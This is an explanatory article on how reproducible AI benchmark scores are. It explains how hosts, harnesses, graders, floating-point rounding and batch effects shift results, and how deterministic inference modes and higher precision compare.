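# How reproducible the benchmark scores behind AI capability claims are

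## What a benchmark score is and what it means to reproduce one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build AI models use benchmarks to support capability claims, which are statements that a named system can do a kind of task to a stated level, such as answering 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. They usually publish the scores in press releases or company blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Only one developer cited scores for 63.2% of those benchmarks, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Many published scores therefore can't be compared with another developer's, and anyone who doubts one has to run the test again. How closely the new score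 should match the original depends on every detail of how the model is tested and its answers are scored.

### From weights to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, its weights. An inference engine, which is software such as vLLM or llama.cpp, runs a stretch of text through the weights and gets back one number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A formula turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

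$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The engine draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually choose. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with $z$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T=0.5$ the first token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" is the usual name for greedy decoding, in which the engine always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in theory the same prompt should give the same text every time. In practice, rounding errors in the arithmetic can still change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied.

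SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports from popular Python projects. For each report, the system receives the text and a copy of the project's code, and has to produce a fix.

A benchmark score depends first on the model's weights, which may not be the ones the evaluator thinks they are. A developer can put new weights behind an old name, and a hosting company can serve a compressed copy. The score also depends on the engine that runs the model, the hardware and the hosting company. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, goes through these factors. Epoch AI also tested the effect of the hosting company by running several models with public weights on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and changing only the host. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some of the differences arose because a few hosts returned empty answers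 and others cut answers off below the length limit they advertised. The intermediary that passed requests to Amazon's Bedrock service did not send the correct "reasoning effort" setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

The prompt can also vary. GPQA Diamond is a simple benchmark (a question, four options, an instruction to choose), yet Epoch AI found that four public code libraries each implement it differently. The instruction is worded differently in each, and only some add a general message about being a helpful assistant. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeats with nothing changed varied about as much, so the prompt hardly mattered for this model on this benchmark.

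A model answers a GPQA question by writing one piece of text, but fixing the bug in the bug report means opening files, running code, reading error messages and editing, none of which a bare model can do. It needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and retries. The model and harness together make an agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step the agent takes in an observation from its environment and whatever is relevant from memory, proposes an action drawn from the model's probabilities, checks it and carries it out. The action changes both the environment and the memory, and the next step starts from there. The loop matters for reproducibility because an unusual token that may do no harm in a single answer can make an agent open a different file, which changes everything the model reads afterwards. Two attempts that began identically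 can therefore end with different fixes.

Xu advises evaluating the agent as a system rather than the model inside it. Epoch AI found that switching the harness while keeping the same model changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A score reported with only the model's name therefore omits the harness, which can change the result by more than many of the gaps between competing models.

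The environment for our task is a container, a sealed copy of a computer system holding the project and the exact libraries it depends on. Containers can break, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Web access adds another problem, because an agent may find the benchmark's answers online.

The grader comes next. For a bug fix, it is the project's own test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is usually a few lines of code that look for a letter in the answer. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, or as a simulated customer for the agent to talk to. That model has its own weights, engine, prompt and temperature, so the whole chain applies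 to it too.

The last step is averaging, which can also change the score. A system that solved 334 of the 477 problems above would score 70.0%, or 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For the scores on its public site, it normally resolves such errors before reporting, so the same model could score differently under the two rules. Evaluators also choose what to average. The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, Anthropic calculates pass^3 as 0.75³, or about 42%. The same agent's pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

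### Repeatability, reproducibility and stability

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had standard definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members are eight international scientific and standards organizations, maintains them in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. Under the third edition, a test of repeatability keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location the same, and the repeats are close together in time. A test of reproducibility allows the locations, operators and measuring systems to differ. A fourth edition went out for a vote in April 2026, and ISO's draft *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps entries for both terms.

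For benchmarks, repeatability is agreement between runs in an unchanged setup, where a run is one pass of a system through the whole benchmark. Reproducibility is agreement between runs when the hardware, the software or the evaluator differs. Metrologists treat both as kinds of precision, and therefore as matters of degree, which the JCGM notes people usually express as a standard deviation or something similar. It is therefore better to ask how many points a score moves between laboratories than whether it is reproducible. Neither term means much until someone lists the conditions. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), which applies the metrologists' vocabulary to language research, insists on listing them. "Reproduced on different chips with the same harness and prompt" is informative because "reproduced" alone could cover anything from rerunning the same code to an independent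 reimplementation.

Stability is agreement between scores from before and after an update to the model, the benchmark or a dependency (other software that the test relies on). The metrology vocabulary also defines stability, but as a property of measuring devices, which does not cover changes in the object being measured. Repeatability and reproducibility do not cover them either, since both require measurements of the same or similar objects, and a model update changes the object. If a score falls from 71% to 64%, an outsider cannot tell from the number alone whether the model got worse or an unchanged model was measured inaccurately.

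### Three standards of agreement

Even when the conditions of two runs are on record, saying that the runs agree can mean at least three things. The strictest is that their text is identical, token for token. A looser standard is that their scores match within a margin stated in advance. The third is that the systems rank in the same order both times.

In a hypothetical case, systems A and B each run a 100-task benchmark three times, and the evaluator has stated a margin of 3 points.

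| Runs | System A | System B | Compared with the first runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71 | 69 | |
| Second, same setup | 70 | 72 | Scores agree, ranking does not |
| Third, different host | 62 | 60 | Ranking agrees, scores do not |

A buyer choosing between A and B learns from the second pair that the benchmark cannot separate them. For someone who needs to know whether A clears a threshold of 65, the second pair is no trouble but the third is a serious problem. Neither person needs the output text to be identical between runs, and with sampling switched on it almost certainly wasn't. Even with scores as close as 71 and 70, A might have failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved seven it had previously failed.

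Meeting the strict standard does not guarantee meeting the looser ones either. If a language model does the grading, it can mark the same answer correct in one grading run and incorrect in another.

The margin can come from the standard error. If the questions are treated as a random draw from a larger pool, a score near 77% on a test of 198 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198}$, about 3 points. Epoch AI therefore could not call its spread of 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond a real difference. Reproducibility can also be checked by comparing rankings, as *Metrology for AI* already did in 2019. It treated benchmarks as measuring instruments and tested one of them, a list of word pairs with human similarity ratings, by collecting the ratings again from new people. One of its two measures of reproducibility was the rank correlation between the old and new data, though the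 ranked items were word pairs, not AI systems.

Requiring identical text is almost unworkable for agents, and at least one benchmark explicitly drops the requirement. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), in which agents work with simulations of an electricity grid, separates a deterministic task layer from a probabilistic agent layer. Given a fixed list of the agent's actions, the simulator and scoring code should return the same verdict every time. But the agent's next action can vary because of sampling, updates to hosted models, the timing of tool calls and the way the agent recovers from a simulator error. The paper therefore defines an agent result as reproducible when independent runs give "statistically stable values of the declared metrics", even if the transcripts differ.

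One of their tasks shows why that is sensible. The agent has to repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing four control settings, in at most five tries. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten sessions, but they typically settled on different values for the four settings. Requiring identical transcripts would count a second successful repair as a failure to reproduce the first.

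The definition's weakness is that it doesn't say how stable is stable enough, and ten sessions are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. On a second task, screening the grid for dangerous faults, Zhang and colleagues report a 70% success rate for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Seven successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A second batch with four successes, or with nine, would not contradict the first. With so few sessions, results can look reproducible mainly because very few outcomes would count as a disagreement.

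### Evidence that lasts, and evidence of the right thing

Reproducibility matters more when people or other programs choose agents based on stored test results. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) propose a public registry for agents, similar to those programmers use to download software packages. Each capability claim would link to an evidence record, a stored object that connects the claim to the runs behind it. They plan to examine whether this evidence reproduces across environments and repeated runs, whether it stays stable when the model or a dependency changes, and whether it is related to the agent's later success at real tasks.

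These are plans, and the only measurements in the paper concern search, with 24 queries over eight agents. But the three questions are well chosen, and they correspond to the terms above. The first covers both repeatability and reproducibility, and the second covers stability. The third is different in kind, because an agent's evidence could pass the first two perfectly and still predict nothing.

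That third question is about validity. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world). It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as separate items. A score can be reproducible without being valid. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task may tell the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. An agent that saves it elsewhere will fail on any hardware and for any evaluator until the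 task is fixed. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is probably broken.

A grader can also mark a good answer wrong. In a test that involved booking a flight, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure. Scores can also be steady but mislabeled, as with the Bedrock fault, where all three effort settings performed alike because two of them were never applied.

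A sound benchmark with an overly broad name is a harder problem than broken tasks, which can be fixed. Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular benchmarks in the category they call "general knowledge application", and found that their creators claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering, especially mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, surveyed 64 benchmarks for agents and robots. Only five explicitly assess whether the system anticipates the effects of its actions, and only three whether it checks the outcome. A success rate on the other benchmarks may be entirely reproducible and still not measure either skill separately.

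Random variation between runs limits how well a score can predict later outcomes. The score's expected correlation with any outcome is at most the square root of the correlation between repeated sets of runs. If two sets of runs over the same group of systems correlate at 0.64, neither can be expected to correlate with a measure of real-world success at more than 0.8, however well the designers chose the tasks.

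## Why the same model and prompt can give different answers

Under greedy decoding, a repeated prompt can give different text only if the $z$ values change. These values change slightly because computers round when they add, and the order in which an engine adds numbers affects the rounding. That order depends on things the person sending the prompt does not control.

### Rounding and the order of addition

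Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that only seven of those bits store the binary digits after the leading 1. That leaves 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 256 and 512, the values are 2 apart, so BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

Suppose the engine gets a token's $z$ value by adding 256, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If it starts from 256, the first addition gives exactly 257, which is halfway between two available values. The standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbor whose last stored binary digit is 0, here 256. The next three additions also round back to 256, so the total is 256. If the engine adds the four 1s first, it gets 4, and 256 + 4 is exactly 260. Another token with a score of 258 therefore ranks above this one if the engine starts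 from 256, but below it if the engine adds the 1s first.

Real engines seldom make errors this large. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, often keeps its running total in a 32-bit format, FP32. FP32 values between 256 and 512 are only about 0.00003 apart, and both orders above give 260. But the kernel then usually stores the total in BF16, a 16-bit format. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes this step for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. If two orders give 258.99997 and 259.00003 in FP32, the stored values are 258 and 260, so a difference of about 0.00006 becomes a difference of 2. A model repeats sums like this in every layer, and the small Qwen3 model that Cankaya studied has 36 layers.

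### How other people's requests change the order

A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and it can add new requests and drop finished ones between tokens. Kernels divide their work differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two processors. When one row arrives alone, the kernel splits it between the processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When four rows arrive, each processor takes whole rows and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. With BF16 rounding at every step, the row 256, 1, 1, 1 sums to 258 when processed alone and 256 in a batch of four.

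The server may also split a single request in different ways. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, sums over all the earlier text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the kernel groups this sum differently if the server reads 150 tokens at once than if it reads 100 and then generates 50. The grouping can also depend on whether the server still holds the start of the prompt in memory from an earlier request.

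Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, can also vary in their answers for a reason unrelated to rounding. Each sub-network can have limited capacity, so tokens from other users' requests may affect which sub-networks a given token passes through, according to *DiFR* (2025).

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the chance order in which GPU threads finish does not explain why language models give different answers. If you multiply the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the post points out, you get the same bits every time, although the chip is running many threads and rounding constantly. A popular older explanation held that when a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, whichever thread finishes first adds its number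 first. Yuan and colleagues, for example, wrote that thread scheduling determines the order.

Numbers are added in random order only if the program uses an atomic add, an operation that lets threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The computation that produces a model's next token typically doesn't use one, so a server given exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same output. But each user sends only one of those requests, and the output that user gets varies with the server's traffic. This also happens on servers that use ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

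Cankaya's measurements mostly support this account. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed fixed. Changing the batch size usually changed the results, but changing the wording of the other requests in the batch never did. For prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens, batch size had no effect while the model processed the prompt. One exception was a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, which gave different results on identical repeats when a particular fast kernel was off, because the replacement kernel in vLLM used atomic adds. The older explanation is therefore sometimes right, though such kernels have become rare.

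Thinking Machines Lab also tested how much batch effects change the text. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A test of one prompt on one model is weak evidence of how often answers diverge in general, but it is strong evidence about the cause, because the lab deliberately changed only the kernels.

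### How one token changes the rest

Under greedy decoding, rounding changes the text only where the two most probable next tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two answers to the same question diverge at such a point. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each probability had moved by about three percentage points, which is a lot for a rounding effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding mainly shifts probabilities between 10% and 90% and has much less effect on those close to 0% or 100%.

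How common are near-ties? Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, looked at 2.6 million token positions in the output of three small models. At about 1% of them the top two $z$ values were less than 0.1 apart, which makes the favorite at most 10.5% more probable than the runner-up. Moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU typically shifted this gap by 0.063. From these measurements they estimate the probability $p$ that any one token flips. The chance that a text of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere is then

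$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.003$, which is within the range their figures imply, a 200-token answer has a 45% chance of diverging and a 1,000-token answer has a 95% chance. The formula is rough, with predictions typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, and it assumes a change of GPU. When only the make-up of the batches changed, 95% to 99% of the gaps stayed exactly the same, so flips were much rarer.

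After a flip, the model reads the new token as part of its text, so every later probability changes. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a Llama model one at a time, then again at six per second. The two answers to each request typically matched for the first few hundred of their 512 tokens, but after the first difference, the next usually followed almost immediately.

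A model's text can change without changing its final answer. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark through SGLang, another widely used inference engine, at three levels of traffic. The text from Qwen3-30B changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33.

Long reasoning makes answers vary more between runs. A model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers has more chances to pick a different token, and an early change can send the rest of its reasoning down a different path. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens often have very close probabilities in reasoning models, which makes a switch between them more likely. An agent that takes 40 steps of 500 tokens each writes 20,000 tokens, and every step is a new request that may land in a different batch. A different token in a command also changes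 what the agent reads next.

### Remedies and what they cost

Setting a random seed does not guarantee repeatable output, though many people expect it to. A seed fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, points out that it does not prevent batch effects. These can change the probabilities, so the same draw can select a different token.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the batch effects by always dividing a sum in the same way. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might split the tokens into four parallel pieces of 250 to keep the chip busy, but use a different number of pieces under different traffic. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the length of a piece, which gives three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232 regardless of traffic. This fixed division is often not the fastest one. An 8-billion-parameter model took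 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

SGLang gained a deterministic mode later the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test. The deterministic mode also computes its random draws from a seed, so runs above temperature 0 can repeat too. At launch it did not support mixture-of-experts models or more than two GPUs per model. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues were running it on a mixture-of-experts model across four GPUs.

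vLLM has a similar mode, which the current documentation, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, still labels a beta. An earlier version of the documentation from vLLM required NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation or newer. The mode now also works on the older A100 generation and on some AMD and Intel chips. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

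| Mode and date | Cost compared with standard settings | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, September 2025 | 34% more time on average | LMSYS |
| SGLang, January 2026 | Up to 56% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM, August 2026 | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second | Zhao and colleagues |
| SGLang, November 2026 | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM, November 2026 | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues |

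The rows measure different things on different models, so they do not show that the modes have become slower. The slowdown depends heavily on traffic, and the worst November figures come from servers whose queue of requests kept growing. One user who needs deterministic output can also slow down everyone else. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang, making just one of them deterministic cut the whole server's throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

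An evaluator who runs a benchmark overnight on rented GPUs can probably accept that, but a company with millions of customers has good reason not to. Whoever runs the server has to switch the mode on, so outside testers of a hosted model usually can't use it.

Several newer designs slow generation less. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy tokens during generation. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though it wastes most of the chip's capacity when few requests are active. LLM-42 generates text normally, recomputes recent tokens in fixed-size groups, and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. Detent fixes only the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, and it adds 8% to 11% to the typical time per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report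 on a Chinese developer's model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference "with minimal performance overhead". If that is right, a lab that writes its own kernels can have determinism with almost no loss of speed.

A deterministic mode is still worth checking on the specific model being used. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared raw $z$ values bit by bit under SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes, each with two different attention kernels. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton attention kernel, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between the values computed as the model generated text and those computed when it read the same text back. With Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every kind of test. Many of these differences would be too small to change a token, and Gemma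 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Newly written kernels can also bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of kernels written by AI agents, reports 19 confirmed violations of batch invariance among 83 released artifacts.

Another approach is to use higher precision, which makes the rounding errors smaller without changing the order of operations. LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 but does all the arithmetic in FP32. In twelve tests comparing three types of GPU, Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast gave different texts on at most 0.51% of problems in any test, and seven tests had no differences. More precision would reduce the remaining differences but not eliminate them, because the number of near-ties falls only in proportion to the size of the gap, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth of the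 flips. LayerCast is also slow, since the chip has to read a 32-bit copy of every weight.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, uses FP32 arithmetic and adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. The layers that do most of the arithmetic produced identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But it uses the engine's usual kernels for attention, and one mathematics problem still produced different texts on different chips.

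### The limits of a deterministic run

ReproFuse is unusual because it aims for agreement between different GPUs. Most of the other guarantees hold only within one setup. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or numbers of GPUs per layer. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes a similar system, treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment. Part of the reason is that the circuits that multiply matrices add numbers in a hardwired order that differs between chip generations. Software matters too, and Cankaya saw a model's internal values change by 1% to 5% after major updates to the kernel libraries. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers kernels that keep results the same when the number of GPUs changes, but GPU count is only one of the conditions that can differ.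 Someone who repeats a deterministic run on another GPU or a newer engine should expect some of the text to change.

The prompt can also change without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that tests that ran past midnight could show differences on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. These differences looked just like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

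Even a perfectly repeatable run may be unrepresentative. On the same 1,319 mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B scored 93.63% in SGLang's deterministic mode at every level of traffic, and either 94.16% or 93.48% under Detent, depending on the settings. All three scores would repeat exactly, and there is no reason to prefer any one of them as the model's true score. The gap between 93.63% and 94.16% is seven problems, which is well within chance. An evaluator who repeated just one of these runs ten times would see no variation and could easily mistake that for precision.

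Deterministic output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that always returns the same token, which would pass any test of determinism. A deterministic mode does help trace causes, though. If the text changes after an edit to the harness and everything else is fixed, the edit must be responsible.

Yuan and colleagues recommend running a benchmark several times with random sampling, if the budget allows, and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. If only a single greedy run is reported, they advise using FP32.

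## Experiments that change the hardware or the inference software

Experimenters can measure how much the setup alone affects a score by keeping the weights and questions fixed and changing one part of the setup at a time. Yuan and colleagues varied GPUs and batch sizes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared inference engines. Pape's team also changed the GPU, which affected scores far less than changing the engine did. The largest differences between engines came mostly from default settings that a tester can correct.

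### Twelve setups for the same model

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan's NeurIPS 2025 paper, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were limited to 2,048.

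Each model ran in vLLM on two or four GPUs, either NVIDIA A100s or L40Ss, with batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The team tested all 12 combinations in three number formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 and FP16 both take up 16 bits, but BF16 stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, while FP16 stores ten. FP32 stores 23. The main tests used greedy decoding.

Scores varied most across the 12 setups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length. In the paper's tables, both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst setups was wider. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so the gap was at least 20 points,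 or six problems. On the A100s alone, scores ranged from 36.7% (11 problems) to 53.3% (16 problems).

Changing the GPUs made this model's score on this test vary nearly as much as if a weighted coin toss had decided each problem. At an accuracy near 45%, 30 independent tosses have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / 30}$, or 9.1 points.

The other results varied much less. On the four larger benchmarks (MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and three sets of programming problems), the two reasoning models had standard deviations between 1.0 and 2.3 points in BF16. The other two models stayed below 2 points even on AIME'24, where their answer lengths typically varied by 100 to 200 tokens. The 9% figure comes from a reasoning model on a very small test, so it is a poor guide to benchmark scores in general.

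### What higher precision changed

In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.33% on AIME'24 in all six A100 setups. On MATH500, its scores ranged from 86.6% to 87.0%, compared with 85.4% to 88.6% in BF16. Even in FP32, the text of 24% of this model's answers to the hardest programming problems, and 30% of the other reasoning model's, varied among the 12 setups.

Yuan's team reports that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method also scored 43.33% in all six A100 setups and used 34% less memory than full FP32, but it saves little time.

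Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison with a third GPU type, the H100. In ordinary BF16, the generated text differed between at least two of the three GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. They also tested autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keeps the fastest. It chose the same version on all three GPU types for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine shapes because two versions were almost equally fast, so even two identical machines can add numbers in different orders.

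Higher precision has helped in other kinds of tests too. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that can fill in several tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. Their accuracy differed between L40 and A100 GPUs in BF16 but agreed to two decimal places in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tried a fix that needs less computation, recomputing only the model's final layer in FP32, and only where the top tokens were nearly tied. This made more outputs match exactly across number formats on every GPU tested, but the gain varied widely by model and GPU. For the small TinyLlama model, it was 22 percentage points on an A10G and 12 on an A100. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 3 points on the A10G and as much as 20 on another GPU.

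The perfectly repeatable 43.33% score in FP32 also underestimates what the model can do by about 11 points. Yuan's team ran the same model in FP32 at temperature 0.7, with 64 attempts per problem, and it averaged between 53% and 56%. Pape's team notes that greedy decoding can make this particular model repeat itself. That probably explains much of the variation in answer length as well, since one setup may finish an answer normally while another loops until it reaches the token limit.

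Hardware still affects scores when answers are sampled, but averaging many attempts makes the effect small. In BF16, the standard deviation of the model's average AIME score across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64. In FP32 it was 1.2 and 0.7, so with 64 attempts the FP32 scores varied more than the BF16 scores. Random draws alone could produce spreads of this size, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of rounding. More attempts reduce both, so an evaluator doesn't need to separate them.

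### Looking at probabilities instead of scores

Final scores can miss differences between hardware, because a token's probability can change a lot without changing any answer. Yuan's team therefore also measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the texts diverged. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's probabilities had a typical standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16. They varied slightly more on A100s than on L40Ss.

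Fu and colleagues made a similar measurement on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, running each of ten exam questions 50 times alongside other questions. The variation was almost the same on all four chips. It was also similar for four models from different companies and for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

Even if rounding disturbs all these models about equally, some benchmark scores move more than others. Fu's explanation follows from the formula that turns $z$ values into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their $z$ values changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. A change of 0.1 moves a token from 50% to 52.5%, but one at 99% only to 99.1%. A model that usually gives its next token a high probability, or that writes short answers, will therefore have steadier scores.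 Fu's team suggests estimating a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run, which would take far less compute than repeating the whole benchmark, but the team has not tested how well the estimate predicts changes in scores.

Yuan's team changed the type and number of GPUs at a fixed batch size, and found more variation when that size was small. Fu's team changed the other questions in the batch on one chip, and found more variation with large batches. Because the two experiments tested different things, neither result shows evaluators a batch size that is safe in general.

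### Five engines on one GPU

Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. They tested five: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. For reference they used Hugging Face's transformers library, which runs models more slowly.

All the main tests ran on one H100 in FP16, with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so other requests couldn't interfere. The team also applied each model's chat template (the fixed text and markers around a user's message) before passing the prompt to the engine, so every engine should have worked from the same text. They ran each combination of model, engine and benchmark with twelve random seeds.

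The five models had 4 to 30 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, already familiar from earlier sections, plus SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). This table gives the difference in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores:

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
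| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Repeating the test on the same setup would not have revealed these gaps. DeepSeek scored 61.87% on GSM8K with all twelve seeds in Ollama, and 78.47% with all twelve in transformers. Two evaluators, one using Ollama and the other transformers, could each report a standard deviation of zero while their scores differed by 16.6 points.

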